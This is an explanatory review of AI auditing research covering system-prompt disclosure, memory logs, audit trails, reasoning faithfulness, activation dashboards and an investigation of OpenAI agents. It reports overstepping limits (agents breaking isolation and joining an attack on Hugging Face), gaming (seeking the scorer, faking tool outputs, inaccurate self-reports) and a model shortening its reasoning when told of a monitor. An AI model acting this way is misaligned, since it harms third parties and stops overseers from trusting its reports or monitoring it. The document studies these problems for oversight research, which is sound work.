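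Anthropic and xAI already publish some of their prompts, which shows at least that a company can do so and stay in business. Publication also lets outsiders check what changed without relying on the company's account. In July 2025 Grok adopted racist personas and posted hate speech, and xAI blamed unauthorised changes to its system prompt. xAI's public repository shows that on 9 July the company deleted a line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and on 12 July it added a similar line. On 15 July it removed a line permitting vulgarity and added an instruction not to base answers on the stated beliefs of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk.

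When a company publishes its system prompt, readers still have to trust that the product uses that text. Other companies that build on its model may also add prompts that stay hidden. None of the studies here measured whether publishing a prompt leads to more successful attacks, which is the main point the two sides disagree about.

Lin and colleagues propose a third arrangement, in which developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would keep the text confidential, judge it against standard criteria, and issue either a public certificate or a report on what to fix. Brundage and colleagues likewise argue that auditors of advanced AI in general must have secure access to safety details, because many of these are legitimately confidential and need expert interpretation. Confidential review would also solve AISPA's authenticity problem, because auditors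 would receive the text from the company instead of from a leak.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh criticise this kind of certificate in an August 2026 article, *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*. They argue that certifying a prompt certifies what the developer intended, not what the model does. A company could write the prompt an auditor wants and shape the model's behaviour by other means, such as further training. Writing such a prompt would be easy, since eight well-chosen sentences would give any product full coverage under AISPA's scoring. A certificate issued before release would also go out of date quickly, as the three edits to Grok's prompt in one week show.

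They recommend that auditors ask for a prompt's history, including who approved each change and why, and retest the system's behaviour after every update for needless refusals as well as unsafe replies. This would take far more work than reading the text. It would also leave users dependent on the auditor, which may suit those who want reassurance but not those who want the whole prompt, the option that received 27% of choices in the survey. Neumann, Pi and Singh suggest a short public summary with fuller details in the settings, and an auditor could check the summary's accuracy. Someone would still have to decide which lines are too sensitive to publish, and the company has an interest in withholding more.

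## Checking a companion chatbot's account of its own memory

An auditor who obtains a system prompt can read it, but a chatbot's memory is a process that runs for weeks, and users mostly learn about it from the chatbot's own statements. Companion chatbots, which companies build for long-running personal conversation, generate statements that they remember users, understand them and have changed through knowing them. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, checked such statements against the run records of Lita, a companion they built and deployed.

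### How Lita's memory was supposed to work

Lita ran in spring 2026 on the workplace messaging service Slack. Nine of the researchers' colleagues in Japan used it for about a month, and it often opened conversations itself. The software around its language model kept the last 20 turns of conversation and three longer-lasting stores:

- long-term memory, with up to 100 facts about each user
- the user model, with observations about each user's habits, at most three on each of four dimensions
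- the self-narrative, with up to 50 notes in which Lita recorded what it had "noticed" about itself

The design called for the user model and the self-narrative to accumulate. Each new note starts with a confidence of 0.3, and the software compares it with the notes already in the store. If one matches, it raises that note's confidence by 0.1 instead of storing a duplicate. A contradiction lowers the confidence by 0.15. A note counts as settled at 0.7, which takes four matches. When a store is full, the software deletes the note with the lowest confidence. A weekly step was also supposed to condense the self-narrative.

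For every reply, the software put the eight self-narrative notes with the highest confidence and the top two user-model notes on each dimension into the prompt. If Lita told someone that their conversations had changed it, this was the mechanism that could have made the statement true.

### What the logs showed

To get testable claims, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 draft seven statements about Lita's character from a copy of the self-narrative, and Ikeda revised them. The nine participants rated each statement against their own experience in an anonymous questionnaire, which also asked about Lita's memory. The researchers then worked out what evidence would settle each claim, looked for it in the write logs, source code and transcripts, and classed the claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved.

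Lita had written to its stores 839 times. All 253 long-term facts survived. The user model had received 402 notes and the self-narrative 184. No note had ever matched another, and every note still had a confidence of 0.3.

The cause was in the source code, where the comparison split each note into words at the spaces and required two notes to have three words in common. Japanese text does not put spaces between words, so the software treated each note as one long word. No two of the 50 notes left in the self-narrative had a word in common by this method. The weekly step never ran because no part of the program called it.

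Because every note had the same confidence, the software deleted the oldest notes first and filled each prompt with the eight oldest that remained. The user model lost 296 of its 402 observations. Ikeda and Ishikawa stress that it lost the largest share for the people who talked most. It kept 12 of 61 observations for the most talkative person and 10 of 15 for the least talkative. But much of that pattern follows from the store's limit of 12 observations per person.

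In the table, 0% is the bottom of the rating scale, 50% the midpoint and 100% the top.

| Claim | Participants' rating | Record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Sound-related words in 18.2% of the messages it initiated, against 3.5% of participants' messages | Supported |
| It remembered earlier conversations | 66.7% | All 253 facts kept, 39 of them fetched more than once | Supported |
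| It understood my interests | 50.0% | 73.6% of observations deleted, none reinforced | Designed process did not work; understanding by another route unresolved |
| It changes and grows through conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | No matches, and the weekly step never ran | Designed process did not run; change by another route unresolved |

Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that users can check a companion's self-description when the evidence is in its behaviour or in themselves, but not when it is in the system's internal workings. They argue that users who see some successful recall then give credit to processes they cannot see. The ratings are weak support for this argument. A midpoint rating is not much of an endorsement, the participants were right to doubt that Lita had changed, and seven of the nine had sessions of under five minutes. The researchers call their argument an interpretation of the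 pattern, not a measured effect. The evidence from the logs and the code is much stronger and doesn't depend on the participants' opinions.

### Replaying the rule with a language model as judge

A broken comparison might not matter much if no notes matched. The researchers therefore replayed all 184 self-narrative writes in order, with the same limit of 50 notes and the same confidence rule, and used GPT-4o to judge which notes matched. For each pair, it assessed whether both notes recorded the same specific realisation and whether storing the later one added anything about Lita.

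| Comparison rule | Matches | Notes deleted | Notes settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| As deployed | 0 | 134 | 0 |
| Same realisation | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Later note redundant | 47 | 87 | 2 |

The results depend heavily on the wording of the question. Before the replay, the researchers tried three versions of the redundancy question on the 15 most similar pairs of notes. The judge matched all 15 pairs when asked whether the two notes shared an underlying theme, and one when told to answer no if the subjects differed. It matched six with the version the researchers adopted, which asks about the disposition behind the notes, whatever their subject. They preferred this version because its match rate fell steadily as the pairs became less similar, so they chose the wording partly by its results. On another set of 398 pairs, the judge using the adopted question matched 5.8% in Japanese and 0.3% in English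 translation.

Two members of the research team then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the judge's answers or each other's. One called 36 redundant and the other 24, but they had only nine in common. They agreed on 58 pairs in all, and two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree on about 57. Cohen's kappa is therefore close to zero:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.58 - 0.573}{1 - 0.573} \approx 0.02$$

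Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Where the two coders agreed, they accepted 7 of the judge's 17 matches and 39 of its 41 rejections. The researchers used these error rates to adjust the replay result, which raised the share of writes that matched from 25.5% to 37.5%, with an interval from 22% to 56%. When they used only one coder as the standard, the adjusted share was 52% or 63%, depending on the coder.

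The replay shows that the store probably contained a lot of repetition, but it gives no usable estimate of how much. It also can't show how a repaired Lita would have behaved, because different notes in the prompt would have led to different later notes. The finding that the deployed rule never matched anything did not rely on a judge.

### Why only a record of the process would do

The fault wasn't noticeable in conversation. Lita talked fluently and, because its long-term store worked, recalled facts correctly. Participants could use a command to list what Lita had stored about them, but the list didn't show what the software had deleted or whether it had ever reinforced a note. Ikeda himself worked through two copies of the self-narrative while preparing the questionnaire, four months before the audit found that the notes had never accumulated.

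Reading the model's activations would not have helped either, because the comparison was ordinary code outside the neural network. An auditor might have recovered from the activations which eight notes the model had received, but not that they were merely the oldest or that the software had deleted 134 others.

Coding agents also describe their own work, and researchers can compare many of their reports with logs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared them for 5,115 sessions and found that the average report mentioned 9.4% of the actions taken. This isn't evidence of dishonesty, because any summary leaves things out and the median session had 59 actions. However, a study by Tang and colleagues of 20,574 coding sessions, cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned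 behaviour.

### Capture, store and use

An operator has to set up the record before anything goes wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) divides the work into three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code attached to existing software record events such as a change to the prompt template, and staff enter approvals and exceptions. The store layer keeps these events in a log that allows additions but no edits. In the use layer, auditors check that the log is intact, filter it by model or deployment, and reconstruct what was running at a given time.

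Each event has an identifier, a time, the responsible person or program, the event type, the model and deployment concerned, and a field for details. It also has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The software computes the hash $c_i$ of event $e_i$ from the event and the hash before it:

$$c_i = \mathrm{SHA256}(e_i,\, c_{i-1})$$

If someone later edits an event in the middle of the log, its hash will no longer match, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will notice. The auditor can't tell from the chain alone if the operator has also recomputed every later hash or cut off the end of the log. To detect this, an outside party has to hold a copy of a recent hash.

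Ojewale and colleagues designed their events around the life of a model, from training to deployment, so a companion's operator would have to add events for memory. Lita's case suggests that each write should record which notes the software compared and whether it found a match. A log of stored notes alone doesn't show whether a comparison found nothing or never ran. The case also suggests logging an event each time a scheduled step, such as the weekly condensing, is due, so that a missed run can be detected.

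### One reply, traced

Suppose, as an invented example, that a companion recommends peanut noodles to a user who mentioned a peanut allergy weeks earlier. The log entry for that reply could look like this:

| Field | Content | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Event and time | reply-5521, 2 April, 18:40 | Which writes came before the reply |
| Model, prompt template, settings | Model version 3, template 14, temperature 0.6 | How to rerun the reply |
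| State of memory | After write 212 | Whether the allergy note existed |
| Search text | "dinner ideas" | What the software looked for |
| Candidates and scores | "likes spicy noodles" 0.71; "cooks on Thursdays" 0.64; "allergic to peanuts" 0.52 | How the allergy note ranked |
| Notes fetched (limit 2) | The first two candidates | Which notes the search returned |
| Origin of each note | User's message, or the system's own inference | Whether the user ever said it |
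| Assembled prompt | Link to the full text, with its hash | Whether the fetched notes reached the model |
| Reply and filter actions | Link to the text; no filter acted | Whether a component changed the answer |
| Previous and current hash | Two fingerprints | Whether anyone has edited the entry |

In this case the fault is in retrieval, because the note existed but ranked third when the software fetched only two. If the store had held no such note, the auditor would check the write log to see whether the software had deleted it or never saved it. If the software had fetched the note but left it out of the prompt, the code that builds the prompt would be at fault. If the note had been in the prompt, the model would have failed to act on it, perhaps because another instruction interfered. From a log that listed only the fetched notes, the auditor could not tell whether the note had ranked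 too low or was missing from the store.

The distinction matters because memory systems fail in different places. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) traced errors by agents that have to keep track of what they and the user have agreed. With LangMem, 46% of the errors arose when the software wrote the memory and none in retrieval. With A-Mem, 5% arose in writing and 55% in retrieval. Adding memory to one agent also made it 14 percentage points more likely to treat its own unaccepted proposal as agreed with the user. The entry therefore records each note's origin. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a system called GAIA avoids the problem by accepting only the user's own statements as evidence about the user.

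### Who keeps the record

The people who ran Lita also audited it. The participants were their colleagues, and both people who checked the judge were on the research team. The main finding is still credible, and more convincing than a log with no faults would have been, because the researchers had little reason to invent a fault in their own product.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) formalize this difference in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. One verified violation contradicts the claim that an agent always follows a rule, even if the operator keeps its own log and might have left out events. Supporting that claim requires evidence that no violation is missing from the log, which the operator's own log can't provide.

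In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a program that runs coding agents falsify its own log in 28 runs. The log's hash chain verified every time, because the false entries were there from the start. A second log, kept outside the program, let them detect 64 of 66 alterations in another set of records, with no false alarms on 84 clean ones. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

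An outside log of this kind would capture the prompts that Lita's software sent to the model. It would miss the comparison between notes, which happened inside the operator's code, unless the memory store ran as a separate service with its own log. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, and many companions may not count as high-risk.

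### Personal data in the log

A record detailed enough to trace the peanut error contains the user's health information and private messages. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users, and 28% contained personal data as European privacy law defines it. Only 4% of all the memories followed a message with a request such as "remember", although its keyword search may have missed requests worded differently. A full log would duplicate this material and also keep notes that the software had since deleted.

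Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging hashes and redacted summaries, with the full text under stricter access. This lets an operator erase the text while the chain of hashes stays valid, but the auditor can then no longer read what the model received. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) instead encrypts the contents and lets the operator disclose single events. Its designers explicitly do not promise that every event reaches the log. Anonymity also limited Lita's audit. Because the questionnaire collected no names, the researchers couldn't test whether the people whose observations the software deleted most often were the least satisfied.

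### Fetched is not the same as used

Even a complete record can show that a note was in the prompt but not whether it affected the answer. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, had GPT-5-mini answer 1,540 questions about long conversations, with five fetched notes and again with none. Across nine memory designs, only 11 to 29% of the fetched notes were relevant to the question. In 7 to 29% of cases, the answer was the same with and without the notes. Unchanged answers were most common where the search worked worst, so in many of these cases the notes probably contained nothing useful.

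To establish that a chatbot used a memory, an auditor has to run the deletion test from the logged state of memory, comparing replies with and without that memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) applies this test to unsafe replies and attributes one to memory only if the reply is safe without it. The result also depends on what the auditor uses as the baseline. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), assistants turned a user's passing remark into a stored note about anxiety, numbers or forms, and the researchers measured how often later answers left out important information. A Gemini model did so 14 percentage points more often with the note than with no memory, but only 3 points more often than with a memory of the same chat without the remark, a difference that could be chance. An auditor who had used only the empty memory as a baseline would have blamed the remark for an effect that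 came mostly from having any earlier chat on file.

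## What readers learn from a model's written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can appear above an answer without having led to it. People are still more likely to rely on it than on any other intermediate stage, because it looks like an explanation and they can read it without a probe or a run record.

A model's written reasoning can mislead readers in two ways. It may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't match what actually produced the answer. Or it may be faithful and the reader may still misjudge it, for example by missing an arithmetic error. Teaching people to read more carefully would not make the text faithful, and readers could still overlook mistakes even if it were.

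### Six versions of the same reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested the readers. They had GPT-5 solve each problem in six formats:

- a direct answer, with no worked reasoning
- step-by-step reasoning, the plain format that follows the instruction "Let's think step by step"
- a majority vote, in which the model makes five attempts and the reader sees one that reached the most common answer
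- a plan, followed by its execution
- a series of smaller questions that build up to the full one
- a general solution template, filled in for the problem at hand

The problems covered school arithmetic, factual questions that combine several pieces of information, and logic puzzles. From 140 candidates, the researchers kept the 27 that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, so that participants would compare the formats and not the answers.

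The researchers analysed responses from 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. Each person saw three problems of one type, each in all six formats and in random order. One problem tested whether they followed the structure of the reasoning, another tested whether they could find errors, and the third measured how far they trusted the reasoning.

To test understanding, the researchers asked participants which step led most directly to the answer, which step supplied an important supporting fact, and where the reasoning changed approach. They considered the correct answers too hard to define, so they measured how far participants agreed, using Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the most important step, α was low, ranging from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats. Between 45% and 64% of participants said that the reasoning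 changed approach somewhere. The figure was 48% even for the direct answer, which isn't meant to contain any reasoning, so some participants may have named a step only because they were asked.

For the error test, Lim and colleagues inserted one mistake, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into some of the reasoning. The table shows how often participants picked the flawed step, how often they reported an error in correct reasoning, and how many of the 50 preferred each format overall. Five saw no difference between the formats.

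| Format | Found the flawed step | False alarms | Favourite of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 3 |
| Step by step | 95.5% | 7.7% | 11 |
| Majority vote | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0 |
| Plan, then execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 13 |
| Smaller questions | 90.5% | 20.8% | 11 |
| Template | 52.2% | 17.4% | 7 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain step-by-step reasoning better. The plan format beat plain reasoning by only two votes, and the difference in false alarms also appears to be only a few judgments. Each participant judged each format once in this test, and the false-alarm rates of 20.8% and 7.7% fit 5 of 24 judgments and 2 of 26. The main results include no significance tests.

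The gap in finding errors is more convincing. The rates fit 21 of 22 for plain reasoning and 12 of 21 for the plan, and a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. But participants did nearly as well with the smaller questions, another popular structured format, as with plain reasoning, so structure in general isn't the problem. Participants had also seen the same problem in other formats, some without the error, so they could have found a mistake by comparing versions. The rates also don't all cover the same mix of problems, because the researchers put errors into the factual questions in only two formats, the smaller questions and the template.

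The study provides the least evidence about trust. Plain reasoning received the highest average rating for reliance, 4.04 out of 5. But trust is appropriate only if people trust right answers more than wrong ones, and the study could not test this because the problems used for the trust ratings all had correct answers, so high trust was justified.

### When half the answers are wrong

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used a design that can detect misplaced trust. Participants saw eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly. They were high-school graduates, chosen because they could follow an explanation but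 probably not solve the problems.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five versions. One showed a summary of the reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the original text.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
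| An explanation arguing that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table supports this only for the one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who read the reasoning were somewhat better judges than people who saw only the answer, and their overall accuracy (60.4%) equalled that of people who read arguments for and against.

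The arguments for and against produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about one standard error. A larger study would have to confirm it.

The participants were poor judges of how helpful the explanations were. When they called the full reasoning helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. They also rated the one-sided explanation helpful more often (83.0%) than the actual reasoning (56.5%), although a different model had written that explanation afterwards to justify an answer it was given.

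The best layout may also depend on the task. *Graphionale* (2026) compared reasoning shown as text with reasoning drawn as a graph. The graph helped people decide when to trust the model on verbal logic problems, mainly the hard ones. On visual puzzles, it made those decisions worse at every difficulty level.

### Which earlier sentence mattered?

In both studies, participants judged whether the reasoning was sound. An auditor often wants to know instead what role a particular sentence played. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell.

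They defined dependence by deletion. Take a question $q$ and the sentences $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$ that a model has written so far, and let $M$ be the sentence it writes next. The next sentence depends on an earlier sentence $s_c$ if removing $s_c$ alone changes its meaning:

$$M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(q, s_1, \dots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

The model always picked its most probable token, so random variation could not have caused the change. Another language model rated the similarity of the two versions from 0 to 10, and the researchers used only clear cases, those rated at most 2 or at least 8.

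In one example, a model is asked how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model restates these facts, writes "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," and a little later writes that each sprint is 60 metres. Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences this later statement depended on. The correct answer is the "Hmm" sentence, though the sentence that had already given the sprint length seems the more natural choice. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model would have started to write what it should find first. Deleting the sentence with the length changed little, presumably because the question still contains the figure.

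Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions, with a hint showing how the text would have changed. On average they got 29.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Those who took longer, had a technical background or used AI more often did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the participants chose the same sentence, but only 40% of those choices were correct.

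Participants' average score combines 37.8% on reasoning by DeepSeek R1 with 20.9% on reasoning by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen3-32B score is below chance, so the sentences that seemed important to readers were often the wrong ones.

This is good evidence that people can't tell by reading which sentence shaped the next one. It's weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer. Someone who sees that James runs 3 × 3 × 60 metres has followed the arithmetic, even without guessing that a filler sentence affected the wording. The definition also misses the influence of a fact that appears twice, because deleting one copy leaves the other. And all 15 problems were simple school arithmetic. Auditors still need a deletion test to support a claim such as "the model refused because of this sentence", however obvious it looks.

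### Does the text match what produced the answer?

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding something to the prompt that sways the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions without choosing C. An auditor asks them again, adding that a professor believes the answer is C. The model now chooses C on 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the professor in 10 of those, a mention rate of 25%. In the other 30, the reasoning gives some other argument for C and leaves out the reason for the change. A few answers might have changed anyway, so the auditor also repeats the questions without the hint and counts how many move to C.

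Turpin and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2023. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. The experiment described earlier, in which a formula rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for even numbers, was a similar test, and the model never mentioned the reward.

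If a model rarely mentions a hint that influenced its answer, its written reasoning is leaving out a real influence, but frequent mentions don't show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. The auditor also has to know the influence in advance, so the test can't find one that nobody suspected. A hint is also easy to leave out, because a model can follow it without working anything out. But when a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, its answer must depend at least partly on those steps.

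The other common test changes the reasoning but not the prompt. Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning and let it continue. In the sprint problem, an auditor could change 3 × 60 = 180 to 3 × 60 = 190. A model that relies on this line will answer 570 metres. A model that still answers 540 either did not use the line or corrected the mistake, and the auditor has to read what it wrote next to find out which.

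A model may also settle on its answer before the text gets there. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether the sum of four numbers was even. Its reply had to run to five lines and end with a verdict of yes or no. At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated how probable the model considered each outcome:

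$$\delta = S(\text{yes}) - S(\text{no})$$

$S$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model would state that answer next. When δ is 2, yes is about seven times as likely as no, or 88% against 12%. The researchers counted the model as committed once one answer reached this level and stayed ahead until the verdict.

The model stated its verdict at about token 43 and, on average, committed to it 17 tokens earlier. In a variant that asked which of two sums was larger, it stated the verdict at about token 37 and committed 31 tokens earlier, so it had usually committed within the first few tokens. It answered this variant correctly 84% of the time, and some of its early commitments were to wrong answers. A simple linear readout from one layer's activations tracked δ closely (correlations of 0.93 to 0.96), though it worked less well on prompts with different wording.

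The answer was decodable from the activations before the text stated it, but this doesn't make the text unfaithful. In the even-number task, a reader who can already see the sum also knows the verdict before the last line. The comparison task is harder to explain this way, because the model had settled on an answer before it could have written out two sums. Whatever it wrote after that probably did little to decide the answer. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that δ controls the answer, and changing the activations to shift δ did not reliably change the final answer. They tested a small model on tasks that it could nearly do without writing out the steps, and a long, difficult problem could give quite different results.

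### Reading the records of 1,200 agents

Unlike such experiments, investigations of real incidents involve long texts and have no known answers. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation began exchanging messages. Roughly 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to establish what the agents did and why, largely from their written reasoning. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

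Their two main sources were a copy of the message board the agents had improvised, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full, unsummarised reasoning.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, which over-represents the agents most involved. For the last visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, selected by a plain search for mentions of the main board between 7 and 13 July. To check coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts were missing small parts, so the text they had covered a little over 90% of that activity. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents,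 but the set includes only those that used the board, so it provides no evidence about the others.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could and found serious mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one account did not make clear that the agent it described had plainly acted maliciously and deceptively.

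GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents had taken part, and its agents accounted for about 5% of the activity. METR found no instance of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule this out. The model could therefore have misread the transcripts, and people could then have misread its account of them.

### What the investigators could say about motives

To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators had analysis agents tag the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

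| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about, or gaining access to, the program that scored their tasks | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. The tags alone can't establish this, since the top two rows have 97 and 89 agents, and the investigators didn't have time to check the tags closely. Other evidence supports the conclusion better. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the required answer for any of their tasks. Their reasoning shows that they held it back because they expected the scorer to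 read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. METR understands that OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Without the written reasoning, it would be hard to explain why agents that already had the answers continued the attack for days.

These are still only stated motives. An auditor would normally test them by removing the passages about the scorer and rerunning the agent to see whether it still joined. The investigators could not do that because OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity, including for its own researchers. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate with other agents might explain why agents accepted assignments, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

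The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately faked, although all the cases the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. The investigators found no agent that had succeeded in editing its transcript afterwards, but they could not rule it out, partly because agents had gained further access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July, before OpenAI copied the board on the 20th.

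In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their efforts were mostly aimed at an automated scorer. This is one of the less secure findings, because it depends on how well the analysis agents recognised deception, and METR itself suspected they were too charitable.

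Outsiders can check little of this. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30 of these, so they paraphrased some of the others. METR took no payment. It acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some decisions during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

### A model that writes down less

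The investigation was possible because the agents wrote so much down. On 3 September, eight days after METR published its report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes in its *Safety overview* (2026) as its most capable broadly deployed model. OpenAI said in the system card that Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its written reasoning compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well a reader of the reasoning, usually another model, can tell what the model is doing. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card also reports that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, which would mean that shorter output can't fully explain the decrease.

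Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters this was not intentional. In the same article, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx calls the loss of insight into models' reasoning an even bigger deal than the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also said it would deploy the model with additional monitoring of its reasoning, though the lower scores suggest such monitoring will catch less than before. OpenAI (2026) later updated some of the card's alignment evaluations and noted on 22 September that it had added Astra's results on the new versions, so the launch figures may not be the latest.

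The system card also reports an evaluation in which simply telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. One evaluation can't show why this happens, and it doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. But an auditor who announces the monitoring may get less reasoning to read than they otherwise would.

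## Showing a model's activations to its users

When a model writes out less of its reasoning, its activations matter more to anyone who wants to know how it reached an answer. Few users could use the raw numbers, so several researchers have translated probe scores into a display beside an ordinary chat window. Researchers can show fairly easily that people like such displays, but it is much harder to show that the displays make them better judges of the chatbot.

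### What a chatbot assumes about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype called TalkTuner in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They suspected that chatbots answer differently depending on what they infer about the user, and wanted users to see those inferences. They used GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights to generate 13,900 conversations in which the user had a specified age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then trained linear probes on the Llama model's activations, each to distinguish one category from the rest, such as older adults from all other ages.

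The software adds an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and the probe reads the activation at the final token of that sentence. At the best layer, these probes classified 94 to 98% of held-out conversations correctly. The added sentence may prompt the model to make a guess it would not otherwise have made. However, another set of probes read the final token of the user's own message, with nothing added, and still reached 91 to 96% accuracy.

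The researchers had trained that other set for steering. For each attribute they wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and generated two answers to each while steering the activations towards opposite categories. GPT-4 then matched the answers to the categories correctly for 93 to 100% of the questions. Steering with the reading probes worked for only 80 to 93%. As in the deception experiments, the directions that read a property best did not influence the model most. In one test, the model first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. The information can therefore be decoded and can change the answer, although steering this strong may exaggerate its effect in ordinary conversation.

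The dashboard shows the model's best guess for each attribute and its confidence as a percentage. The user can pin a guess to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer accordingly.

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner, 16 of them students or researchers. Each planned an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine, using plain chat for one task, the dashboard for another, and the dashboard with its controls for the third. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's inferences about users' age, gender and education were correct 78% of the time, well below its accuracy on invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, its inferences were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

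A display of a model's activations can accurately show what the model has inferred about a user even when the inference is wrong. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot was representing him as a woman. The reading was a success for an audit because it explained the suggestions.

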